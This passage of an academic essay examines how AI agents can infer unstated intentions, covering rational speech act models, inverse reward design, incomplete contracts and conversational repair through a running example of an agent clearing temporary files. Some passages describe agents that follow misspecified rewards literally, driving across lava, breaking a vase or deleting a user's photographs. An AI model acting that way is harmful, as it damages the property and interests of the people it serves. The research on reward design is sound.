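Coelho Mollo and Millière also doubt that pictures and bodies are what matters, but for a different reason. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do throughout their lives, and a model that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would connect words with sights and movements in detail, but it would still have only recordings. They reason similarly about real systems. CLIP was trained to match one kind of data, pictures, with another, captions, and nothing in that training rewarded it for being right about the world. In SayCan, a language model broke instructions such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot, but the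 robot's successes and failures never changed the model. But they accept that an agent in a virtual room had learned what "dax" referred to, because its training rewarded it for picking up the right object. By that standard, training a coding agent on whether its programs run correctly would do more to give its words meaning than adding a camera would.

Tools can supply facts about a situation, but only if the agent looks for them, and a situation has too many features to check them all. The model's training on text helps a good deal in choosing what to check. For example, the agent may infer that a folder full of images from August contains holiday pictures, and check whether there is a copy elsewhere. But its tools won't reveal that a man in one of the pictures died last winter if the owner never wrote that down.

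Interaction may give machines practices as well as facts. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes agents that started without language and developed their own signals while training together on a task. It argues that these signals meet Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game, since the agents used them regularly, in a coordinated activity, with a public standard of correctness. If so, machines need not inherit every practice from human writing. But the designers decided what counted as success when they chose the reward, whereas the flatmates could decide between themselves whether reheating a takeaway was cooking. The owner and her agent have some of that freedom when they talk. She can say that the folder isn't temporary after all, perhaps for a reason that occurred to her only when the agent mentioned it.

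## What could pragmatic models add to a specification?

When the owner asks her agent to "clear the temporary files", the agent can infer that she does not want an empty disk, because she would probably then have said "clear all files". Pragmatics is the study of how people convey and infer more than their words literally say. Some researchers have modeled this kind of reasoning mathematically, and a few have applied it to reward functions as well as sentences.

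### Learning from what the speaker did not say

Paul Grice, whose view of communication Cohen and Perrault built into their theory of requests, explained in 1975 how hearers do this. He assumed that people in a conversation cooperate by following certain maxims. A speaker tells the truth, gives as much information as the occasion needs, stays relevant and expresses herself clearly and briefly. A hearer who expects this can infer what she means from what she chose to say. If Anna says that some of the apples are red, Ben will usually gather that the others are not. Her sentence would also be true if they were all red, but then she could have said "all" with no more effort.

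A rational speech act model puts numbers on this inference by having a listener and a speaker reason about each other's choices. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out the basic version, which Michael Frank and Noah Goodman published in 2012. It has three layers:

literal listener: L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

speaker: S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

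pragmatic listener: L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Here u is an utterance and s is a state of affairs that the speaker may want to convey. P(s) is the prior, the probability the listener gives s before hearing anything. ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if u is literally true of s and 0 otherwise, and C(u) is the penalty for saying u, such as its length. The sign ∝ means dividing the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The speaker's rationality, α, sets how reliably she picks the most useful utterance.

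The literal listener considers only which states fit the words. The speaker imagines talking to the literal listener and prefers words that would lead him to the right state. The pragmatic listener imagines that speaker and infers from her words what she wanted.

Suppose the owner wants either outcome A, in which only the temporary files are gone, or outcome B, in which every file is gone. She can say "clear the temporary files", which literally fits both outcomes, or "clear all files", which fits only B. With equal priors, no costs and α = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

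1. On hearing "clear the temporary files", the literal listener gives A and B a probability of 1/2 each. On hearing "clear all files", he gives B a probability of 1.
2. A speaker who wants A has only one true thing to say, so she says "clear the temporary files" with probability 1. A speaker who wants B says it with probability ½ / (½ + 1) = 1/3.
3. The pragmatic listener who hears "clear the temporary files" therefore gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

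If α is 4, a speaker who wants B compares (½)⁴ with 1 and says "clear the temporary files" with probability 1/17. The pragmatic listener then gives A a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/17) = 17/18. The theory does not determine the right value of α, but an agent needs one to know whether the chance that the owner wants everything gone is 1 in 4 or 1 in 18. According to Scontras and colleagues, researchers usually fit α to people's choices, most models use values up to about 20, and its value has no direct theoretical interpretation.

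The model accounts for the occasion through the listener's prior. If the owner has just mentioned that she is selling the computer, the pragmatic listener might start by giving B a probability of 9/10. With α = 1 and the literal listener as before, the probability of A is now 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3) = 1/4. The listener now favors B on hearing the same words, because the prior outweighs the evidence from her not saying "all".

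When the priors are equal, the speaker's rule is a product of three factors:

S₁(u | s) ∝ ⟦u⟧(s) · (1/n(u))^α · exp(−α · C(u))

where n(u) is the number of states that fit u. Scontras and colleagues match these factors to Grice's maxims of truth, informativeness and manner. His maxim of relevance has no factor of its own in the basic model, although some later versions add the question that the speaker is trying to answer.

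The predictions of such models are sometimes wrong, although Scontras and colleagues write that they "consistently prove correct". In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication*, Yun, Stacy and Gao (2021) had 21 students play a game on a grid with five coloured shapes. The student knew which shape was the target, and could walk to it or send a partner one word for a colour or shape. Each step cost money. In some trials a barrier made one of the other shapes expensive for the partner to reach. In the simpler trials of this kind, students sent a word that fitted both the target and the shape behind the barrier 91.4 per cent of the time, apparently because they expected the partner to ignore that shape. A simulated speaker based on the rational speech act model never sent that word.

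The model failed because its listener treated every shape that fitted the word as equally likely. A defender could give the awkward shape a low prior, which would probably improve the prediction. But the researcher would then be supplying the students' insight about whose job it was to fetch what, and using the equations only to work out its consequences.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

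*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same reasoning to reward functions and compares the designer to the speaker. In its example, an engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward for those kinds of ground and checks that it works. Later the robot comes to a stretch of lava, which she never considered. If it takes the reward literally, it may drive straight across.

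Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind, and not as a definition of what she wants everywhere. They assume that a designer tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the setting she is thinking about:

P(r̃ | r\*, M) ∝ exp(β · V(r̃, r\*, M))

P(r\* | r̃, M) ∝ P(r̃ | r\*, M) · P(r\*)

M is the setting the designer had in mind, r̃ is the reward she wrote, and r\* is the reward she truly wants. V is the value, judged by r\*, of what a robot following r̃ would do in M. A high β means the designer is good at writing rewards. The first line models the designer in the same way that the speaker's rule models a speaker. The second line is used to infer r\* from r̃, just as the pragmatic listener infers what a speaker meant from what she said.

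The file-clearing agent's designer might have written a reward of 10 for an empty temporary folder and tested it on computers whose folders held only cached pages. She could instead have written a longer reward that also gives −500 if a photograph is lost. The agent considers two possible aims she might have: either she doesn't care about photographs, or she values losing one at −500. Both rewards lead to the same behaviour on the test computers, so a designer with either aim was equally likely to write the short one. The agent therefore learns nothing about photographs from her choice.

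If the test folders had contained photographs and the designer had still written the short reward, the agent could conclude that photographs don't matter to her. If they did matter, the short reward would have given her −500, instead of the 0 she would get from an agent that left the folder alone. With β = 0.1, she would have chosen it with a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. The agent can treat an omission from the reward as evidence only if the designer could have noticed the difference it made.

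The agent must still decide what to do when it is unsure. If it thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that photographs matter, emptying a folder of them has an expected score of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 500 = 4.9. This is higher than the score for leaving the folder alone, so an agent that maximises the expected score would delete the photographs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible rewards, and an agent that did this would keep the photographs.

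"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of the squares on the test maps were lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This was true even when a robot had no category for lava and observed each square only as 50 numbers. The task was much harder when the designer's reward depended on a classifier that recognised only the familiar kinds of ground. The designers were simulated too, so the experiment does not show whether people write rewards as the formula assumes.

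Planning for the worst case also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as carefully as lava. This could be a considerable problem for an owner with a full disk, since nearly every folder contains something the designer never tested.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) gives the example of a designer who writes a self-driving car's reward with clear weather in mind and forgets that the car should slow down on wet roads. It proposes letting designers write a separate reward for each setting and having the system treat all of them as evidence about one underlying aim.

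Researchers have extended this approach to sentences about what someone wants. In *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022), a parameter sets how much the modelled speaker tries to get the right action now and how much she tries to describe her preferences so that the listener can choose well later. The owner who says "delete the cached pages" is mainly trying to get an action now, whereas "I never need cached pages, but I keep every photo" mainly describes her preferences. In the simulations in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), instructions worked best when the speaker knew what situation the listener was in, while descriptions worked best when it could be any of several. The simulated listener could also infer how far ahead the speaker was looking, which would help the agent decide whether today's request should affect next month's cleaning.

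### How much does a person need to say?

The owner may leave out a detail because she expects the agent to guess it, has never thought about it or does not care. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, separate these cases on a "ladder of specification". The examples in the table apply the ladder's rungs to the request.

| Rung | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overspecification | Says more than is strictly necessary | "Clear the temporary files, not my documents." |
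| Full specification | States every relevant detail | She lists the exact files to delete. |
| Pragmatic underspecification | Leaves out something that matters to her | She expects the agent to spare unsaved work. |
| Indifferent underspecification | Leaves out something that does not matter to her | The agent may delete the files in any order. |

In pragmatic underspecification, the speaker may have something definite in mind, trust the listener's judgement, or discover only after seeing a result that she had a preference. In all three cases a bad guess is a failure, whereas in indifferent underspecification any choice will do.

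Wagner and colleagues define the acceptable results of a task T as a set:

⟦T⟧ = {y ∈ M : c(y) = 1 for every c in C_exp ∪ C_imp}

M is the set of all possible outputs, and y is one output. Each constraint c is 1 for an output that satisfies it and 0 otherwise. C_exp contains the constraints that the speaker stated, and C_imp contains those that she expects in this context but did not state. Unlike a single score, the set of acceptable outputs can include a thousand different results without ranking them. But C_imp fits some rungs better than others. If the owner discovers next week that she cares about recovery copies, it is hard to say that she already expected the agent to spare them today.

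They then ask when ordinary language is a shorter way to specify a result than a formal language. They measure length in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options:

ordinary language needs at least σ + Δ bits

a formal specification needs H + R bits on average

crossover: σ\* = H + R − Δ

H is the average number of bits needed to pick out one exact output. The task's specificity, σ, is how many of those bits the task requires. Δ is the "translation gap", the extra length that comes from using a language suited to every subject, and R is the redundancy of the formal language. Ordinary language can be shorter only if σ is below σ\*, and even then it need not be.

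Suppose a folder has ten files and every combination of keeping and deleting them is equally likely. There are 2¹⁰ combinations, so H is 10 bits. If the owner cares about only three of the files, σ is 3 bits. With invented values of 4 for Δ and 1 for R, the crossover is at σ = 7 bits. Her request then takes at least 7 bits in ordinary language, compared with 11 in a formal specification. If she cares about nine of the files, it takes at least 13 bits in ordinary language and still 11 in a formal specification, so she should list the files.

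The threshold matters only if Δ is larger than R, because otherwise ordinary language could be shorter even for a completely specified output. Wagner and colleagues expect specialised languages to meet this condition but do not measure whether they do. The theorem also assumes that the first attempt succeeds. Repeated attempts make ordinary language take more effort, which lowers the threshold, while the effort of learning a formal language raises it.

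Two features of the theorem limit what it implies for the agent. Wagner and colleagues' comparison assumes that a formal specification always determines the complete output. But the goal in a STRIPS plan is formal and leaves most of the final state open, so formal descriptions can be vague too. The proof also assumes that the agent learns about the desired output only through the description. If the agent can also see which files the owner edited this morning, her request can be shorter than the bound suggests. Ethnomethodologists would expect people to rely on such context constantly.

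As evidence for the ladder, Wagner and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues examined how people used the image generator Midjourney. Over repeated attempts, users wrote longer prompts and adopted terms the program responded to, such as "4k". Some may have been spelling out what they had wanted from the start, and others may have been working out what they wanted by looking at the pictures, but we can't distinguish the two from the length of the prompts.

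### What the law supplies when nobody thought of it

Lawyers and economists have long studied contracts that leave things out. A complete contract would state what each party must do in every possible situation. People can hardly ever write one, because they cannot foresee everything, drafting takes time, and a court may have no way to check some conditions. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably did not intend to require delivery if a hurricane destroyed the crop.

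They argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons, so misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable. In their main example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room, and one day somebody puts a vase in its path. The reward function has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A person hired on the same terms would walk around it. Her contract does not mention vases either, but it includes an implied term against breaking things. If she ignores that term, she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed.

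These implied terms come from courts, customs and other people's expectations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust way of aligning an AI system will have to draw on these outside sources. They do not propose giving the robot a list of norms, which they think is as impossible to write as a complete contract. For example, breaking the vase might be right if the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, but wrong again if those patients regard the vase as sacred.

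Garfinkel's et cetera clause is a similar idea about agreements, but an implied term can also bind someone who objects to it. An implied term also differs from a Gricean inference, because the employer need not have had any intention about vases. In the case of the recovery copies, the agent does not have to find a hidden wish in the owner's request if people generally expect a helper not to destroy unsaved work. The agent still has to judge whether that expectation applies to this owner, and a court might decide the question only after the files are gone.

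Contract economics also suggests that a designer should sometimes reward an easily measured result less than she could. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in 1991 that paying teachers by test scores may draw them away from goals that are harder to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a designer rewards the agent for every megabyte it frees, it may take less care with the files.

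### Three experiments with people

In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) tested whether people interpret the arrangement of objects the way Grice thought they interpret remarks. Sixty people acted as designers, placing identical-looking keys on trays in simulated rooms to help a player work out which key opened which door. Fifty others saw the most common arrangement for each of 30 scenarios and rated how likely each key was to open each door.

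In one room the key lay on a tray equally far from both doors. People thought it probably opened the second door, because a helpful designer with a key to the first door would have put it on a tray on the left. The pragmatic model captured this reasoning, while the literal model used only distances. The table gives the correlation between each model and people's choices or ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

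| | Pragmatic model | Literal model |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' placements | 0.954 | 0.316 |
| Players' ratings | 0.949 | 0.906 |

The result is striking for designers but much less so for players, because distance alone predicted the players' ratings almost as well and the two confidence intervals overlap. Ying and colleagues also fitted the models' parameters to the same data they used to compare the models, which could favour the pragmatic designer because it has more weights to adjust. The pragmatic designer's worst errors came mainly from one scenario, where some people chose the convenient but ambiguous tray, as the literal designer did.

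Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, studied whether people can act on incomplete messages from a machine under time pressure. Their 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers from four simulated drones and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing warned them of either 75 or 30 per cent of the coming problems. One group then heard full alerts, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order the problems arose. The other heard alerts from a planner based on the rational speech act model, which might say only "battery low" when it predicted that the participant would know which drone was meant.

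| Critical problems detected | Planner | Full alerts |
|---|---|---|
| All scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Scenes with 30% of problems briefed | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Scenes with 75% of problems briefed | 85.7% | 82.4% |

The difference in the last row was not statistically significant. People in the planner group eventually clicked on a correct number after 95.3 per cent of the incomplete alerts and 97.9 per cent of the full ones. Measured from the start of the alert, they clicked about half a second sooner when it was incomplete. So people can fill in what a machine leaves out, at least when a briefing has just given them the missing part.

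As Das and colleagues say, the experiment does not show that leaving things out caused the better detection. The planner also chose which problems to mention and when. It announced 94.1 per cent of the problems the briefing had not covered, while the other assistant announced 38.3 per cent. A third assistant that made the same choices but always spoke in full would have separated the two effects, although it would have had time for fewer alerts. The briefings also let the experimenters control what each participant knew, which an agent on somebody's computer has to guess.

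In *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what people leave out when they write instructions. Fifty people watched demonstrations of 15 tasks and wrote what they would tell another person to do, producing 750 instructions. Instructions averaged 9.1 words for one-step tasks and only 15.8 for tasks with three or more steps. As tasks grew, the share of required actions, objects and destinations that people mentioned fell from 0.95 to 0.74. The share they stated directly, so that a reader could identify them without looking at the scene, fell from 0.89 to 0.27.

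Xu and Wu then tested three robot-control models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, on 120 simulated tasks. They used a language model to write instructions that left out different things. The best of the three succeeded 38.0 per cent of the time with complete instructions. When an instruction described objects or places in a way that required looking at the scene, success fell by only 2.8 percentage points. It fell by 11.1 points when the instruction omitted the objects or places, and by 15.2 when it gave only the purpose, such as wanting the objects sorted by colour. On tasks that allowed a collective instruction such as "put all the yellow objects in the left bin", success was 10.4 points lower with that instruction than with each step spelled out.

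People therefore leave more for the listener to work out in the same situations where these robots are weakest. None of the three robots used a rational speech act model, so the study does not test one. But the robots also failed on most attempts when the instructions were complete, which suggests that choosing among possible meanings is only part of the problem. A robot must also turn the right meaning into a series of movements, and no theory of conversation will fix failures at that step.

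### Outcomes that nobody listed

In the calculation about temporary files, the owner wanted either A or B. If she wants a third outcome, C, in which the recovery copies survive, the pragmatic listener cannot infer it from anything she says, because the prior P(C) is zero and zero multiplied by any likelihood is zero. Scontras and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller decides which states and utterances exist in the model. For example, a model of exaggerated prices included only a reasonable set of prices and people's feelings about them.

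Ethnomethodologists studied how people work out what the possibilities are. They did not write about pragmatic models, but by extension of their argument, a model that starts with a finished list of possibilities leaves out what they considered the most interesting part of understanding. Garfinkel made a similar point about the listener who selects from entries coded in advance. The argument also applies to inverse reward design. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the system must know the set of rewards that the designer could have written before it starts.

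The modeller can add C, but then has to decide whether "clear the temporary files" is literally true of it. If it is, then with α = 1 and equal priors, the pragmatic listener gives A and C a probability of 4/9 each and B 1/9, so the model does not settle whether to delete the recovery copies. If the modeller also adds a third thing the owner could have said, "clear the temporary files except the recovery copies", which fits only C, the probability of C drops to 1/6 and that of A rises to 2/3. The owner's words are the same in both calculations, but adding a sentence she did not say makes the listener more likely to delete her recovery copies.

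That inference is sound only if she thought of the recovery copies and decided not to mention them. If she has never heard of them, we can't infer anything from her silence. Rational speech act models can represent an uncertain speaker's beliefs as a probability distribution over several states. This suits an owner who is unsure whether her photographs have a backup, but she has no view at all about the recovery copies. Garfinkel's claim that speakers intend some details to remain open directly challenges the assumption that a speaker has a state s in mind for every utterance u.

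If a modeller added an outcome called "something else", the listener would have no way to update its probability. The update depends on how likely the owner was to say "clear the temporary files" if she wanted something else, and nobody can calculate that without knowing what the something is. A better option is to have a language model propose possible outcomes for each request. Its list would very probably include recovery copies, since people have complained about losing them for decades. The list would still be finite, but it would no longer depend on what one designer thought of in advance.

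The lava experiment offers a different partial answer. Alice had no word for lava and the robot had no category for it, yet the robot avoided it because the 50 numbers for a lava square were unlike anything in the training maps. A system can therefore detect something outside the designer's experience without having it on a list. This works only if some combination of those numbers comes close to what the designer wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that if the robot had only colour values for the ground, probably none of the rewards it could consider would have been right. The agent would have the same trouble if it knew only the age and size of each file, because those numbers don't distinguish the pictures of a man who has died from other files.

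The pragmatic listener resembles someone using Garfinkel's documentary method, since its prior affects how it interprets a remark, and the result can serve as its prior for the next one. But like the students in Garfinkel's experiment who received random answers, it always finds some intention, because that assumption is built into its equations. A researcher can at least write the assumption down and change it, for example by adding a speaker who answers at random, which is a possibility the students did not have in mind.

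Explicit models are also easier to test. Yun and colleagues could show that a particular model was wrong because it predicted 0 per cent where people produced 91.4. Suchman's account of situated action made no prediction that could fail so clearly. The models also represent how strongly the words support one reading over another, and whether the person who wrote a rule had any reason to consider the present case. Neither a bare instruction nor a fixed score contains this information, which an agent can use to decide when to stop and ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer such questions would be the key to dealing with badly specified aims.

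## Can machines take part in repair?

A model of pragmatic inference can tell an agent how doubtful its reading of a request is, but the agent still has to decide whether to act or ask. Suppose the agent is about to delete the owner's recovery copies, and p is the chance that this would be a mistake. A wrong deletion costs 10, and a question costs 1 because it takes up her time. If her answer would settle the matter, the agent should ask whenever

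10p > 1, that is, p > 0.1

In the rational speech act calculation, the listener's preferred reading had a 1/4 chance of being wrong when α was 1, and a 1/18 chance when α was 4. If the same odds apply here, the expected loss from acting is 2.5 when α is 1, so the agent should ask, and about 0.56 when α is 4, so it should act. The owner says the same words in both cases, and the decision depends on how carefully the agent assumes she chose them.

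If she is busy, she may approve the deletion without reading the question properly, so some chance e of a mistake remains even after the agent asks. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 10e. With p = 1/4 and e = 0.2, the expected loss is 3 from asking and 2.5 from acting, so the agent would do better to act without interrupting her.

The threshold also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a wrong deletion is 500 times as bad as having to answer a question, the agent should ask whenever its doubt exceeds 0.2 per cent, which could mean asking about nearly every file. Garfinkel's students found that people quickly tire of such questions. A designer could instead have the agent move files to a bin for a month before deleting them. A mistake might then be only twice as bad as a question, because the owner would just have to find the file and put it back, and the agent should ask only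 if it is more likely than not to be wrong. Similarly, people in conversation can guess because a correction usually takes only a few words.

All of this assumes that the agent can estimate its own doubt. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related estimate in a simulated town. A user who asks "where is Lin Wei?" may also want to know whether Lin Wei is free to talk. A language model scores the gap between the literal question and the probable need from 0 to 1, and this score limits how many facts the agent may look up before it answers. On 100 such questions, agents with the score met slightly more of the unstated needs than agents without it. But the score correlated negatively (−0.33) with how much the extra facts helped. It was useful as a trigger for looking things up, but a designer could not safely use such a score as p.

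Even a perfect estimate would cover only the doubts an agent already has. When Anna asked about Saturday, Ben took her question to be about the wedding. He had no doubt about what she meant, so no rule about doubt would have made him ask. Anna had to notice the trouble, and much human repair depends on the other party doing so. An agent that has never considered recovery copies is in Ben's position. The owner can correct it only if she can see how it interpreted her request and it recognises her objection.

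### Repair in place of inference

A pragmatic listener has to compare the things the speaker could have said with the things she could have meant, which takes a lot of computation when there are many of each. It may take less computation to ask "Which one?" and let her clarify. *A simple repair mechanism can alleviate computational demands of pragmatic reasoning* (van Arkel, Woensdregt and colleagues, 2020) compares simulated agents that reason about each other with simulated agents that signal trouble instead. It measures how often communication succeeds, how much the agents compute and how long the interactions take.

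In simulations by van Arkel and colleagues, agents with a simple repair mechanism could be more efficient because they computed less, but their interactions were longer. (*Mm, Wat?* (2025) cites these simulations as showing that repair also reduces the effort of interaction, which is the reverse of the reported result.) The results also depended heavily on how the repair mechanism worked, so they don't show that repair is generally better than inference. They do suggest that an agent can do some repair without much reasoning about other minds, although cognitive theorists had treated such reasoning as one of the foundations of repair.

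In the simulations in *The treachery of words*, a thesis on pragmatic conversation, requests for clarification helped most when the listener could see that a message was ambiguous. When misunderstandings came from a large asymmetry between the two agents, they instead needed a dialogue in which they could resolve the trouble after it had happened. Pragmatic reasoning alone accounted for much of the agents' success.

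van de Braak, Blokpoel and colleagues, in *Computational mechanisms for resolving misunderstandings*, give an example of trouble that a listener cannot see. You tell a friend that last night's dinner wasn't particularly tasty, meaning the appetizer. Your friend agrees that it was very salty. The appetizer wasn't salty at all, so you have to reconsider which course your friend is talking about. The friend believes that the two of you agree, and only you have the evidence that something has gone wrong.

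To take part in repair, an agent would sometimes have to notice a misunderstanding that nobody has pointed out. Suppose it reports that it has "archived" the holiday photographs, meaning that it has moved them to another folder on the same disk. The owner replies that she can wipe the disk now, then. Her reply shows that she thinks there is a copy elsewhere, though she has not complained or asked a question. To correct her, the agent has to treat her reply as evidence of how she understood its report. According to *Mm, Wat?*, conversational systems struggle to recognise even explicit signals that a user has had trouble with something the system said, and often rely on users to correct themselves with remarks like "no, I mean…".

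### Meanings that partners revise

Repair would be of limited use if the same misunderstanding came back the next day. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked pairs of people to describe unfamiliar shapes to each other repeatedly. The descriptions get shorter as each pair settles on its own names for the shapes. In the basic rational speech act model, each word has a fixed literal meaning, so a pair in the model could not develop such names.

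Hawkins, Frank and colleagues model this process by making the agents uncertain about what words mean to each partner. In a simplified form:

P(θ | D, Θ) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(θ | Θ)

Here θ is what the words mean to this partner, D is what has happened between the agent and the partner so far, and Θ is what the agent expects of people in general. Each exchange can change θ considerably, while Θ changes more slowly as the agent meets more partners.

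Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.9 that the owner's "temporary files" include everything in a folder named "temp". It proposes to empty the folder and she objects. With invented figures, someone whose meaning includes the folder would object 5 per cent of the time, and someone whose meaning excludes it 95 per cent of the time. The new probability is

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32

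If she objects a second time, the probability drops to about 0.02. The agent would start again from slightly below 0.9 with its next user.

This answers much of the objection that formal models treat meaning as a stable property of words. Here, the meaning of "temporary" depends on the history of two particular partners and can keep changing. However, the agent still needs a list of possible meanings, and the calculation gives 0.32 whether she had always meant to spare the folder or decided to only when the agent mentioned it. The agent could therefore predict her next objection well and still misdescribe how she arrived at the first one.

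### Choosing the question

*PLEASQLARIFY* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026) describes a system that translates requests in ordinary language into SQL, a standard language for querying databases, and lets users repair the resulting queries. Such requests are often unclear even to human experts. In one collection of 2,459 interactions in which users asked experts to write queries, 31.9 per cent contained an instruction that needed clarification.

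The system handles a request in four steps:

1. A language model writes many candidate queries for the same request.
2. The system groups together the candidates that do the same or nearly the same thing.
3. It finds features that distinguish the groups. If the user asks what products the company sells, for instance, some queries may return only the product names and others every column in the sales table.
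4. It asks about the feature that should reduce its uncertainty the most, drops the candidates that don't fit the answer, and repeats the process.

Chan and colleagues describe this as an extension of the rational speech act model:

P(m | u, answers) ∝ P(m) · S(u | m) · fit(m, answers)

Here m is a possible intention, u is the request, and S(u | m) is the probability that a speaker with intention m would make that request. The last factor is 1 if m fits every answer so far and 0 otherwise.

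The system measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose the file-clearing agent used the same method and had eight equally likely readings of the owner's request. Under four of them, it would keep the browser's saved pages, so asking about those pages would halve the list and provide 1 bit. Under only one would it keep the photographs. Asking about the photographs would provide about 0.54 bits on average, because the answer would probably be the expected one. The agent would therefore ask about the saved pages first, although losing them would hardly matter. A designer could correct this by weighting each question by the harm it would prevent, as in the calculation about asking or acting.

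In a study with twelve participants, the system helped people recognise readings of their own requests that they had not anticipated. This fits Garfinkel's claim that speakers leave details open, since a question can make someone consider a detail for the first time. The study was too small to estimate reliably how often this happens.

The interface also displays the candidate readings and how each answer changes the query, so users can notice trouble that the system didn't ask about. But if none of the candidates is what a user wants, answering more questions only shortens the list. She has to realise this herself and start again with a different request.

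### What happens when people talk to machines

For decades, conversation analysts have recorded people interacting with machines. *AI in situated action* (Mlynář, de Rijk et al., 2024) reviews 53 such studies published between 1994 and 2022. Of these, 27 involved robots, 13 involved voice interfaces and only two involved chatbots. The search ended in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out. Miscommunication was the main topic of 14 studies. Only 11 used recordings of interactions that would have happened without the researchers, and most of those involved voice or telephone systems.

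Some of the recordings come from homes with voice assistants such as Alexa. An invented exchange illustrates what the studies found. Anna asks her kitchen speaker for a fifteen-minute timer, and it announces that fifty minutes start now. Like a next turn in conversation, the announcement shows her how the system took her request. If the speaker had only said "OK", she would not have noticed the trouble until the timer failed to ring on time. Anna says, "No, fifteen," the same kind of repair she used with Ben. The repair has worked if the device replaces the old timer. If it adds a second timer, it has responded to the word "fifteen" but not to the "no".

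Suppose the system then says that it didn't catch that. Anna cannot tell whether the microphone missed her words or the software failed to interpret them. According to Mlynář and colleagues, several studies found that people in this position tend to assume the machine has not heard them, even when nothing indicates the cause. Anna will probably repeat herself more loudly, which won't help if the machine did hear her. After two more attempts she may ask for a timer for a quarter of an hour instead, and she gets it without her or the system finding out what went wrong. Users of voice interfaces often care more about getting on with the task than about clearing up the misunderstanding.

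People sometimes adapt much further. When a robot interviewer could not process their answers, some people first repeated or rephrased them and then tried commands such as "skip". Others changed their answers to move the robot's script along. The interview could then continue smoothly, but only because they were willing to say something they didn't mean, which left a false answer in the record.

People may also avoid repair with machines. In an experiment by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, participants started repair significantly less often when they knew they were talking to a chatbot than when they thought it was a person. Perhaps they did not expect the chatbot to help, or did not care whether it understood.

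The telephone program Lenny shows how little a machine needs to start a repair. It wastes telemarketers' time by playing a recorded remark whenever the caller stops talking. Lenny sounds willing to chat at first but soon seems to have trouble hearing and speaking, and the callers patiently help. The calls last just under ten minutes on average. Lenny's remarks look like other-initiated repair, but the program has not detected any trouble. The callers make sense of the recordings themselves, as ELIZA's users did with its replies, and they have a strong reason to continue because they hope to sell something.

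In other cases the machine's signal does depend on what has happened. Cozmo, a small toy robot, makes happy and sad sounds. After a happy sound, people usually carried on with what they were doing, but after a sad one they behaved as if something needed fixing first. A sad sound can therefore work like "Huh?", which leaves the other person to work out what the trouble is. It can be useful if the robot makes it only when something has gone wrong.

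Repair becomes harder when machines pass messages between people. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, imagines a head of state who asks an AI assistant to prepare a letter to a defence ministry, without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. Her assistant chooses the more serious reading, the ministry's assistant takes the letter as an order, and the minister reads a summary that mentions no doubt. Nobody in the chain sees both what she meant and how someone else took it. Abbaschian adds that such an agent cannot notice its own misreading. This is too strong as a general claim, because an agent could ask the head of state to confirm its interpretation before it sends the letter.

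### Tests of language models

In early tests, language models rarely checked whether they had understood. Omar Shaikh and colleagues reported in 2024 that models produced fewer "grounding acts" than people. These acts, such as asking for clarification or acknowledging what someone has said, help build common ground, which is what the parties take themselves to share. In 2025 they compared logs of people using language models with logs of people talking to each other, and found that the models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification.

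In another 2025 study, Philippe Laban and colleagues measured how much this can hurt performance. They tested fifteen models on six kinds of task, including writing code and database queries. They split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal one piece per turn. The models scored 39 per cent lower on average than when they received the full instructions at the start. When the researchers put all the pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original wording, so the splitting itself was not the main problem. The models tended to guess the missing details early, attempt a full answer, and then rely too much on it when new details arrived.

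The test has no human comparison, so it doesn't show how well a programmer would cope with instructions that arrive one piece at a time. The simulated user also kept adding details without objecting to wrong answers. A real user might have stopped the model at its first wrong guess or given up.

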